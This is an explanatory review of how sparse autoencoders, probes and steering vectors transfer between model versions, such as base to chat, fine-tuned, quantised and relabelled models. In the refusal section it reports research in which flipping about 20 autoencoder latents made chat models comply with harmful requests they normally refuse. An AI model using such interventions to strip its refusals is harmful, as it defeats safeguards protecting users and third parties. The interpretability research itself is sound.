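# Porting sparse dictionaries, crosscoders and steering vectors between model versions

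## What is carried from one model version to the next, and why?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. They have built tools that read or alter the internal numbers of large language models, for example to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true, or to make it refuse a request that it would normally answer. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice, in which researchers find a direction or train a classifier inside one model, typically from labelled examples, and start from scratch on the next. Porting instead means taking a tool that works on one version of a model, the source, and using it on another version, the target.

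### Activations, directions and the tools built on them

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer takes a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. The programming blog Made of Bugs describes the residual stream as a state, one per token position, that each layer updates. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, credits the idea to a post from the AI company Anthropic on the mathematics of transformer circuits.

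Most of the tools attach to the residual stream. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose it because it is smaller than the model's other internal layers, so working on it takes less compute, and because they expected the middle of the network to hold abstract concepts.

The tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation further along the direction contains more of the concept. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces the idea back to word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word a fixed vector, and lists sentiment, language identity and truthfulness among the concepts researchers have since applied it to. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors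 in Language Models* (2026) separates a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all or nearly all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some approximately are. A single tool needs only the weak form to hold for its own concept. Porting also requires that the target model has a direction for that concept and that somebody can find it.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) distinguishes three claims covered by the word "linear", and each has its own tool. The first is that a simple classifier, called a probe, can read a concept from an activation. The second is that adding a direction, called a steering vector, to an activation can push the model's output towards the concept. The third is that an activation is a sum of such directions, which a sparse autoencoder is meant to recover.

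The simplest recipe for the first two starts from examples with and without the concept. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, fed true and false statements to models of the LLaMA-2 family, averaged the activations of each class, and subtracted one average from the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the mean for true statements and μ⁻ the mean for false ones.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers. Two true statements give (4, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (3, 1). Two false ones give (1, 3) and (1, 1), with mean (1, 2). Subtracting the false mean from the true mean gives θ = (2, −1).

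Reading with θ means multiplying each number in an activation by the matching number in θ and adding the products. The true statements score 7 and 3, and the false ones score −1 and 1. The midpoint between the two means scores 2.5, which serves as the threshold. A new statement with activation (1.5, 2) scores 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1, so the probe classifies it as false. Steering with θ means adding it to an activation while the model runs. Adding it to this one gives (3.5, 1), which scores 6 and lies on the true side of the threshold.

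Whether the model then behaves as if the statement were true has to be measured, because it depends on what the later layers do with the altered vector. Marks and Tegmark used a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. On LLaMA-2-13B, with a direction taken from statements about cities and their negations, they reached 0.85 when pushing false statements towards true and 0.97 when pushing true statements towards false. *MURANO* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for such experiments, reports 0.88 and 0.98 for the same intervention, so the effect is reliable.

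Probes and steering vectors cover one concept that somebody picked in advance. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for many directions at once without labels. It is a small network with two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and σ is a function that removes negative values. Each column of D is a direction in the activation space, and the full set of columns is the dictionary. Training minimises

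‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) reviews the common ways to limit the number of entries used. Early SAEs used an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths. TopK has no penalty and keeps only the K largest strengths for each activation. JumpReLU sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero, and its penalty counts how many remain.

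A latent is one entry of the dictionary, with its strength and its decoder direction. McDougall and colleagues distinguish it from a "feature", the concept a latent is supposed to represent, and the distinction matters a good deal once the underlying model changes. A latent also involves two directions, a row of E that reads the activation and a column of D that writes to it, whereas the worked example had only one. A change in the model can spoil either direction.

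The largest dictionary Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations. Individual latents had recognisable subjects, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning latents up or down changed the model's output to match.

### How much changes between versions

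"The next version" can mean anything from a compressed copy of a model to an entirely new one. The table lists these changes by how much of the old model they keep, from most to least.

| Change | What it does |
|---|---|
| Quantisation | Rounds the weights (the model's learned numbers) to fewer bits, which saves memory |
| Light fine-tuning | Adjusts the weights briefly, often for a single task |
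| Base to chat | Trains a model that only continues text until it can hold a conversation |
| A later checkpoint | Continues training on more text and saves the weights again |
| A new pretraining run | Starts over from random weights with the same design |
| A different architecture | Changes the design itself: more layers, a wider residual stream, or both |

The order is only a rough guide to the damage. Quantisation can do more harm than it appears to. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) ran one unchanged SAE on Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after rounding the model's weights. A latent counted as surviving if its activations on the same text correlated above 0.9 with the originals. At 8 bits, which allow 256 values per weight, 99 per cent of the active latents survived. At 6 bits, 51 per cent survived, and at 4 bits, which allow 16 values per weight,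 12 per cent did. Duan used the simplest rounding scheme, and more careful ones may do better.

At the other end of the table, a tool may have the wrong shape for the new model. The residual stream of Gemma 3 1B has 1,152 numbers per token, and a steering vector of that length cannot be added to a stream of a different length. Models also differ in their number of layers, so their layers do not match one to one. The eleven models that Armstrong and colleagues compared have between 16 and 80 layers.

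There are four ways to reuse a tool across such changes. The first is to run it unchanged on the target model (frozen or zero-shot use in this literature). The second is to fine-tune it on the target's activations. The third is to learn a linear map from the source's activations to the target's and use it to convert the tool. The fourth is to train a new joint tool on both models at once instead of moving the old one. This is usually a crosscoder, an SAE whose latents the two models share.

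### Why not build the tool again?

The obvious reason to carry dictionaries over is that training new ones takes a great deal of data and computation. A dictionary is usually trained on hundreds of millions to billions of activations (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Each dictionary covers one place in one layer, so a full account of a model means repeating the work across many layers, and often at several sites in each (see the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, 2026). The suite of SAEs that Google DeepMind (2024) released for Gemma 2 took about 15 per cent as much computation as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. For Gemma 3, the company had to train a new suite on a larger scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports roughly 110 petabytes of data and over a trillion trained parameters,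 for five model sizes that total about 44 billion parameters.

Someone then has to work out what the new latents represent. A dictionary can have millions of them, too many for a human team to label, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a system in which language models write the labels (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). Even automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars, according to *Group-SAE* (2024).

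Avoiding the work of rebuilding is a much weaker reason to port small tools. Armstrong and colleagues rebuilt a refusal direction, the steering vector that makes a chat model decline requests, from 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, and it had 97 per cent of the effect of one built from a larger set. A tool that can be rebuilt from 32 prompts does not need to be ported. Probes fall in between, because they take little compute but the labelled examples they need may be expensive.

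Another reason to carry a dictionary over, even if rebuilding it were easy, is to compare two versions in the same terms. Separately trained dictionaries don't have the same set of latents. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on the same model with different amounts of data and looked for latents that matched one to one with those of a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent matched strictly after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Dictionaries can differ this much even when the model is unchanged, so a latent that appears only in the new version's dictionary is poor evidence that the model learned something.

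Holding the dictionary fixed avoids this problem. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and reads each resulting model through the original model's SAE. It argues that any change in the latents must come from the model, because the SAE did not change. This is correct, but the fixed SAE alone does not show whether a latent stopped activating because the model dropped a concept or because the concept now lies along a slightly different direction. Comparing models in this way is called model diffing. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts it among the most effective uses of SAEs, while conceding that their practical value elsewhere may be more limited.

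The two motives can conflict. Fine-tuning an old dictionary on the new model saves money and improves the fit, but it also changes the dictionary used to compare the models. McDougall and colleagues accepted this trade-off when they initialized the SAEs for Gemma 3's chat models from those of the base models. They reported that training converged faster and that the resulting pairs allow direct comparison. Their confidence draws on earlier DeepMind work in which most latents did not need replacing when moving from the base model to the chat model.

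### Four senses of "work"

A report that a tool "transfers" can mean at least four things. It may mean that an SAE still reconstructs the target model's activations, which researchers measure as explained variance. It may mean that a probe or latent still detects its concept, measured by accuracy on labelled examples. It may mean that adding a direction still changes behaviour as it did before. The natural comparison here is with the native tool, built directly on the target, and Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as the share of the native tool's effect that the ported one reproduces. Finally, it may mean that a direction or latent still represents the same concept and plays the same role in the model's computation. People usually want this last kind of transfer, but it has no standard score.

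Even within a single model, a direction that classifies well may steer poorly. Marks and Tegmark compared their difference of means with a direction from logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe. The two classified statements about equally well. But when both were trained on the same statements about cities and used to steer LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic regression direction had an effect of 0.33, compared with 0.85 for the difference of means. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar split between a general truth direction and directions specific to one domain. The general direction may be good enough for monitoring, but adding it pushed the model the wrong way, while most of the domain-specific directions pushed it the right way, though the effects were small.

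Reconstruction and detection can also diverge in a ported SAE. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) followed an SAE from the small open model Pythia-160M through five rounds in which the model trained on its own output. Fine-tuning the SAE brought reconstruction most of the way back to the level of a control model trained on real text. Probes limited to the best few latents still performed worse than in the control, but probes using every latent did not, so the information was still present but spread over more latents than before. This difference did not clearly appear in the larger Gemma-2-2B.

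Successful steering does not establish what a feature means either. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) distinguish between features that predict sentiment, features that can steer it, and features the model itself uses to determine it, and they call for a different test of each. They cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that a direction can combine a component that tracks a concept but has no connection to the output with a normally dormant component that can change the output. Swapping activations along this direction passes the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the model's answer as predicted, but by a route the model never uses without the intervention.

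## Why can a direction not always be copied unchanged?

Copying a steering vector into another model assumes that each coordinate of the residual stream, meaning each position in the activation vector, carries the same information in both models. A transformer's design does not fix which coordinate carries what, and anyone with the weights can reorder the coordinates of a trained model without changing its output. *SELF* (2025), which presents a method for detecting copied models, describes this as a way to disguise a stolen model, since applying the same reordering throughout the model means its weights no longer line up with the original's.

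### A relabelled model with two coordinates

Model A is the two-coordinate model from the earlier worked example, with truth direction θ = (2, −1) and a threshold of 2.5. Model B is the same model with its weights changed so that wherever A computes (h₁, h₂), B computes (−h₂, h₁). The later weights change to match, so A and B produce identical outputs for every input. For example, if a later layer of A computes 3h₁ + 5h₂, the same layer of B multiplies its coordinate 1 by −5 and its coordinate 2 by 3, which gives the same number, −5 × (−h₂) + 3h₁ = 3h₁ + 5h₂.

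A statement with activation (1.5, 2) in A has activation (−2, 1.5) in B. Converting the truth direction in the same way gives (1, 2), so the statement still scores −2 + 3 = 1. The table shows the effect of adding different steering vectors to this activation in B, with the truth score measured along (1, 2).

| Vector added in model B | Resulting activation | Truth score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−2, 1.5) | 1 |
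| (2, −1), copied from A | (0, 0.5) | 1 |
| (−1, 2), reordered but with no sign change | (−3, 3.5) | 4 |
| (1, 2), fully converted | (−1, 3.5) | 6 |

The copied vector moves the activation at right angles to the truth direction, so the score does not change. The copied probe also fails, because in B, (2, −1) gives negative scores to all four original statements and so classifies the two true ones as false.

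Correcting the order of the coordinates but not the sign gives 60 per cent of the full effect here only because the coordinate whose sign flips is the smaller one in θ. For the vector (0, 1), the correct conversion is (−1, 0), but omitting the sign change gives (1, 0), which pushes in the opposite direction.

### Which relabellings a transformer allows

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which rearrangements leave a transformer's output unchanged. The argument starts with the weight matrices. Let R be the matrix that turns an original activation x into the relabelled one, x′ = Rx, and suppose that R preserves lengths and angles, so that RᵀR is the identity. A weight matrix W that reads from the residual stream becomes WRᵀ, and the relabelling cancels:

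WRᵀx′ = WRᵀRx = Wx

If the residual stream is rotated by R, a matrix W that writes to it becomes RW, so its output is in the new coordinates. The computations inside the attention and feed-forward blocks stay the same. If we consider only the weight matrices, this works for any rotation R.

The restriction comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the activation, usually before it enters each block. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number called a gain. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the coordinates before applying the gains.

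Subtracting the mean rules out most sign flips. The activation (3, 1) has mean 2, so subtraction leaves (1, −1). Swapping the coordinates first gives (1, 3), which becomes (−1, 1), the same result with its coordinates swapped. Flipping only the second sign first gives (3, −1), which has mean 1 and becomes (2, −2), but flipping it after subtraction gives (1, 1). Flipping both signs gives the same result before or after subtraction, because the mean changes sign too. A LayerNorm model therefore allows any reordering of its coordinates, plus one sign flip applied to all of them.

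RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so changing a coordinate's sign leaves the normalization factor unchanged. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) both have a root mean square of √5. Coordinates can be reordered and can each change sign independently, which gives d! × 2ᵈ relabellings for a model with d coordinates. Sweeney calls these signed permutations. Model B above uses one of the eight possible for two coordinates.

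A rotation doesn't change the root mean square, but it mixes coordinates, so the gains in the normalisation layers multiply the wrong quantities. Two coordinates can mix freely only if their gains are equal in every normalisation layer. Sweeney examined five public models and found no such pair, although up to 345 coordinates shared a gain within a single layer.

Multiplying the normalization gains into the neighbouring weight matrices removes them as an obstacle to rotating the residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this, and rewrites LayerNorm as RMSNorm in a similar way, to obtain models that allow any rotation of the residual stream. *ARO* (2026) points out that the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. After such a rotation, coordinate 17 may be a mixture of every coordinate in the original model.

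Sweeney checked the theory by applying random permitted relabellings to seven models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The output scores changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Independent sign flips in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed the scores by as much as 105.8.

### Recovering the relabelling and converting the tools

If the relabelling is unknown, it can be recovered from activations. Sweeney runs the same text through both models and computes the correlation of every source coordinate with every target coordinate. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard assignment method, then pairs the coordinates one to one to maximise the sum of their absolute correlations. A negative correlation within a pair indicates that the coordinate's sign has flipped.

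Earlier alignment methods looked only for reorderings of the coordinates and matched them by raw correlation. A coordinate whose sign has flipped has a correlation of −1 with its true partner, the lowest possible value, so raw matching ranks the correct pair last. Sweeney proved that if the source coordinates are uncorrelated and half the signs have flipped, raw matching finds only about half the pairs, however much text it uses. On three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, raw matching found between 49.4 and 49.9 per cent of the pairs, while matching on the absolute value of the correlation found all of them. On TinyLlama-1.1B, absolute matching needed only 22 tokens of text to find every pair.

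Once R is known, converting a tool takes one or two matrix multiplications. A steering vector or probe direction θ, and an SAE with encoder E, decoder D and offsets b and c, become:

θ′ = Rθ

E′ = ERᵀ, b′ = b

D′ = RD, c′ = Rc

The encoder then computes E′x′ + b = ERᵀRx + b = Ex + b, so every latent activates exactly as strongly as before, and the decoder returns the old reconstruction in the new coordinates. The latents keep their order, so their labels still apply.

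Sweeney tested these rules on TinyLlama with steering vectors for sentiment, refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). After conversion, the average effects differed from the originals by less than 0.00003, even though the ten largest coordinates of each vector had moved to almost entirely different positions. Sweeney also tested a LoRA adapter, a small trained addition to a model's weights, that classified the sentiment of film reviews on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 94.5 per cent accuracy. In a relabelled copy of the model, the fully converted adapter scored 94.4 per cent and the unconverted one 62.2 per cent. Reordering the adapter without converting the signs gave 52.3 per cent, which was worse than not converting it at all and no better than the 52.5 per cent of the model with no adapter.

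In all these tests, Sweeney had deliberately applied the relabelling, so an exact answer existed. The tests confirm the algebra, but two models that training has made different compute different functions, so no relabelling turns one exactly into the other.

### Models with a common ancestor

A theoretical argument suggests that fine-tuning leaves coordinates where they are. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) points out that a small rotation of the coordinates does not change the loss, the error that training reduces. The gradient therefore has no component in the direction of that rotation and does not push the weights along it.

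This holds exactly only for optimisers that treat all rotations alike, and Adam, a very common one, does not. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that rotating the coordinates changed the matrix Adam learned by about a third of its size, while a signed permutation made no difference beyond rounding error. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument is idealised for Adam and rely on experiments to show that the conclusion still holds.

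One experiment compared four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two random starting points and two datasets. Coordinates matched between models with the same starting point, even when they had learned from different text, but not between models with different starting points, even when they had learned from the same text. Another experiment replaced the tokenizer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, set its embeddings to zero and resumed training. After 4.8 billion tokens, the new embeddings matched the old ones in all 896 coordinates, in the original order. The layers that kept their weights had evidently determined which coordinates the new embeddings used.

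In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in another set of coordinates, the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. Fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, including Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, kept these units in their original order. The units of two 7-billion-parameter models with the OLMo design, trained on the same dataset from different starting weights, did not align at any of four checkpoints.

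Sweeney fitted signed permutations between the residual streams of public models and counted the coordinates whose best match was the coordinate with the same number. The share was 96.2 per cent between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which is the same model trained further on mathematics, and 100 per cent between several small base models and their chat versions. For DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the share was 100 per cent against its direct parent, the Math model, and 89.6 per cent against its grandparent, the Qwen2.5 base model.

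The few coordinates that seemed to move may not have moved. In the base-to-Math comparison, the fit gave 29 coordinates a negative sign, but none of them kept the same partner and sign across four collections of text. Even when a coordinate keeps its place, its values can change. The median correlation between matched coordinates of these two models was only 0.30.

Sweeney then moved tools between the two models in four ways: copying them unchanged, reordering their coordinates, reordering their coordinates and changing signs, and rotating them. SAE error is expressed as a fraction of the variance in the target model's activations, so lower is better, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the mean. The steering effect is the shift in log-probability from negative towards positive continuations, so higher is better.

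| Tool and direction | Copied | Reordered | Reordered with signs | Rotated | Native tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE error, base to Math | 0.673 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 1.115 | 0.329 |
| Sentiment steering, base to Math | 1.176 | 1.133 | 1.144 | 1.342 | 1.716 |
| Sentiment steering, Math to base | 0.938 | 0.891 | 0.851 | 0.794 | 1.433 |

Copying beat every fitted map in two of the three rows, and only the rotation beat it in the other. The fitting could have returned a plain copy, because leaving every coordinate in place is itself a permutation and a rotation. But it maximises the match between activations on a sample of text, and neither the sample nor the criterion is perfect, so it can pair some coordinates wrongly. Each wrong pairing damages a tool that copying would have left intact. For this pair of models, a fit on 27,044 tokens still disagreed with one on 36,010 tokens about 6.4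 per cent of the coordinates.

Copying was the best default here, but it didn't work especially well. The copied SAE explained 33 per cent of the variance, compared with 67 per cent for the native one. The copied steering vectors recovered 69 and 65 per cent of the native effect.

The evidence is also narrow. A single author ran these transfers on one pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models, and tested the SAE and the steering vectors at one layer. Sentiment was the only behaviour steered. The SAE had 6,144 latents and was trained on about 99,000 tokens, far fewer than usual. Sweeney used larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, only in tests with planted relabellings.

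### Models from separate pretraining runs

There is no reason to expect a copied direction to keep its meaning when the target model began from its own random weights. Sweeney's main case is Qwen2-1.5B and its successor Qwen2.5-1.5B, which have the same number of coordinates, so a copied vector at least fits. Zhang and Goldstein could not tell from Qwen's technical report whether the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 continues from Qwen2, as the names suggest. At 1.5 billion parameters, the coordinates suggest separate training runs, since DeepSeek's descendant of Qwen2.5 matched Qwen2 in only 0.2 per cent of positions.

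Sweeney fitted maps between the two models on 70,656 activations pooled from three layers and tested them on the same number of held-out activations. The score was R², which is 1 for a perfect prediction, 0 for always guessing the mean, and negative for anything worse than that guess.

| Map | Held-out R² |
|---|---|
| Identity (copying) | −0.971 |
| Permutation | −0.742 |
| Signed permutation | −0.722 |
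| Rotation | 0.146 |
| Ridge regression (a general linear map) | 0.467 |

Sweeney put all the coordinates on a common scale, and on such data, copying between two unrelated sets of activations would score about −1. So coordinate 17 of Qwen2 is almost no help in predicting coordinate 17 of Qwen2.5. Reordering and sign changes help only a little. The two maps that can mix coordinates do much better, so the models share a lot of information but distribute it differently across their coordinates.

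A few individual coordinates do seem to correspond. In the smaller pair, Qwen2-0.5B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, Sweeney found 28 coordinates out of 896 that got the same partner and sign on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. For the ten with a negative sign, Sweeney pushed each coordinate in one model by eight standard deviations, pushed its partner in the other model, and compared the resulting changes in output. The changes had an average correlation of 0.185 with the sign flipped, −0.010 without the flip, and 0.022 with a random coordinate. The correspondence is weak but real, since the flip helped in all ten cases. The 1.5-billion-parameter pair had only 15 such coordinates out of 1,536, far too few to carry over a dictionary or a typical steering vector.

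## Does a dictionary trained on a base model work on its chat version?

A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the two should use the same coordinates, and the option that takes the least work is to run the base model's SAE on the chat model unchanged. Kissane and colleagues were the first to test this systematically, in July 2024. They used three open base models (Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B) and their chat versions. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, at the same middle layer of the residual stream and on the same text from the Pile, a large general collection. Then they ran each SAE on both models. On a chat model, the SAE trained on that model is the native one, and the base model's SAE is the ported one.

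### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

Researchers splice an SAE into the model to test whether the part of an activation that the SAE misses affects the model's predictions, which explained variance does not show. They run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation x with the reconstruction x̂, and run the remaining layers. They then compare the model's prediction loss L with and without the replacement. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

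loss increase = L(x̂) − L(x)

On Pile text, the chat version of Mistral-7B has a loss of 1.70. Splicing in its own SAE raises the loss to 1.78, and splicing in the base model's SAE raises it to 1.80. These increases correspond to falls of about 8 and 10 per cent in the geometric average probability of the correct token.

Papers often convert this into "loss recovered", a scale on which replacing the activation with zeros scores 0 and leaving it alone scores 1:

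loss recovered = (L(0) − L(x̂)) / (L(0) − L(x))

Zeroing the residual stream raises Mistral's loss to 10.37. Both SAEs recover about 99 per cent of that increase, so the difference between them almost vanishes. Kissane and colleagues concede that zeroing is an unrealistic baseline. The increase in loss from substituting each SAE's reconstruction is more informative.

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Loss increase | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
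|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat | 0.08 | 69.2% | 101 |
| Mistral-7B | base | 0.10 | 60.9% | 126 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat | 0.43 | 76.1% | 27 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base | 0.24 | 59.2% | 18 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat | 0.06 | 79.1% | 60 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base | 6.99 | −1,499% | 219 |

On Mistral, the base SAE is nearly as good as the native one by loss but clearly worse by explained variance. It misses 39.1 per cent of the variance, compared with 30.8 per cent for the native SAE. Both results can hold because loss only measures errors that affect predictions on the test text. The base SAE misses something in the chat model's activations that matters little for predicting the Pile. Whatever chat training added is an obvious candidate, because the model rarely uses it on general text.

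On Qwen, the base SAE raised the loss by less than the native SAE did, even though it explained 17 percentage points less of the variance. One possible reason is that chat training made Qwen worse at predicting ordinary text (its loss on the Pile is 2.99, against 2.29 for the base model). An SAE that has only the base model's directions may drop part of what chat training added, which would push the activation back towards the base model and improve the predictions. If so, the base SAE gets a lower loss because it reconstructs the chat model's activations less faithfully. The results on instructions written by users fit this explanation, since splicing in the base SAE lowered the Qwen chat model's loss from 4.20 to 3.69. But Kissane and colleagues warn that this loss is hard to interpret, because chat training does not teach a model to predict the user's side of a conversation.

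### Where the base dictionary fails

The figures in the table leave out a few activations with unusually large norms (lengths). These came from at most about 0.2 per cent of tokens, mostly the marker that opens a text, newlines, and other tokens near the beginning. The base SAEs could not reconstruct them in the chat models. When Kissane and colleagues included these tokens, the base SAE's explained variance fell from 60.9 to 32.2 per cent on Mistral and from 59.2 to −160.2 per cent on Qwen, while the native SAEs' scores hardly changed.

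A few tokens with very large activations can dominate the score because the error is squared. An activation 50 times longer than usual, reconstructed with the same relative error, adds 2,500 times as much to the total. Developers of SAE suites now tend to exclude such tokens, but in different ways. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Google's two Gemma Scope suites and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, while the suite for Alibaba's Qwen models filters by norm, though its developers don't specify the exact threshold. Explained variance on a new model is therefore hard to compare between papers that count different tokens.

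For Gemma v1 2B, the base SAE failed on the chat model even without the outliers. Its squared error was about 16 times the variance of the activations, far worse than always guessing the mean. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which differ much more between the base and chat versions of this model than in other pairs. This explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of a handful of models. Gemma 2 2B does not have this problem. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an SAE built for the base model raised the loss by 0.863 on that model and by 0.886 on its chat version. The SAE is rather lossy on both, but only slightly worse on the chat version.

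In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Mencattini and colleagues extended the test to models fine-tuned for a particular subject. They ran existing SAEs on a mathematics version of Mistral-7B and a Python version of Gemma v1 2B, and compared each SAE's performance there with its performance on the base model.

| Fine-tuned model | Similarity of activations | Loss increase, base → fine-tuned | Explained variance, base → fine-tuned |
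|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 0.96 | 0.15 → 0.16 | 68% → 58% |
| Gemma v1 2B, Python | 0.67 | 0.51 → 4.21 | 97% → −1,027% |

The similarity column gives the average cosine between the two models' activations on the same text. Computing it doesn't require an SAE, so it could be a quick check before anyone tries to reuse one. However, two models are not enough to set a threshold, and the comparison is uneven because the Python model was two stages of training away from its base model, the first being chat training. The test text was also the SAEs' training text rather than mathematics or Python, so the Mistral result may be too favorable.

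### A short fine-tune repairs most of the damage

Kissane and colleagues then fine-tuned the base SAEs on activations from the chat models. They used 5 million tokens for Mistral, compared with the 800 million they had used to train its native SAE, and 2.5 million for Qwen. This time they left the outliers in.

| Chat model | SAE | Loss increase | Explained variance | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
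| Mistral-7B | base, unchanged | 0.14 | 32.2% | 170 |
| Mistral-7B | base, fine-tuned | 0.11 | 65.4% | 86 |
| Mistral-7B | native | 0.08 | 69.4% | 101 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, unchanged | 0.70 | −160.2% | 46 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 74.2% | 28 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | native | 0.43 | 76.2% | 28 |

With less than 1 per cent of the training data, the fine-tuned Mistral SAE came within 4 percentage points of the native one and used fewer latents per token. This was a first attempt with untuned settings. The fine-tuning experiment did not include the Gemma v1 SAE, so it is unclear whether the method works when the starting point is that bad. It also did not test whether the fine-tuned SAE's latents were as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch.

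This experiment still used text from the Pile, but ran it through the chat model. It shows that a base SAE can adapt to a chat model's activations, but gives little evidence of how well the SAE works on conversations.

### What general text hides

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested this on refusal, which chat training strengthens. They used SAEs trained on base models to look for the latents behind refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. This worked reasonably well. Reversing the sign of about 20 selected latents made the chat models comply with harmful requests that they would normally refuse, so the base dictionaries evidently contain latents that affect refusal in the chat models.

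They also fine-tuned the Gemma SAEs for five layers on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real chatbot conversations, to see whether this produced a better dictionary. They then spliced the original and fine-tuned SAEs into the chat model. The table gives the resulting loss increases, averaged over the five layers.

| Text | Base SAE | Chat-tuned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.24 | 0.18 |
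| Harmful requests in chat format | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| The model's own answers | 0.15 | 0.03 |

On the Pile, the base SAE and the chat-tuned SAE are fairly close. On the harmful requests, the base SAE lowered the loss below that of the untouched model at all five layers, as it had for Qwen. On answers the chat model wrote itself, the base SAE raised the loss about five times as much as the chat-tuned one. Loss recovered again shows little of this difference, at 98 to 99 per cent for the base SAE and 100 per cent for the chat-tuned one. Yeo and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their purposes because they select latents using the prompt rather than the answer, but it matters more for anyone monitoring what a chat model writes.

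The two SAEs differ most clearly in how well they reconstruct the refusal direction. The cosine between the original direction and its reconstruction, which is 1 when the two point the same way, was 0.98 for the chat-tuned SAE and 0.86 for the base SAE. Those values correspond to errors of about 11 and 31 degrees. A base SAE can therefore look adequate on general text and still distort the direction that safety researchers care about most.

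However, the chat-tuned SAE had been trained both on the chat model's activations and on conversational text. The experiment does not separate these two advantages, so part of the gap may come from the kind of text rather than from the change in the model.

### Compressed versions of the same model

Many people run a compressed copy of a model, so it also matters whether an SAE trained on the original works on that copy. It should transfer more easily to a compressed copy than to a chat version, because compression isn't meant to add new behaviour.

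The loss can be as misleading for quantised models as it is for chat models. When Duan rounded Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) improved by 5.6 per cent, yet 19 per cent of the active latents failed the survival test, which requires a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. The perplexities are high for a model of that size, even before rounding, so the improvement may be an artefact, but the damage to the latents doesn't depend on it.

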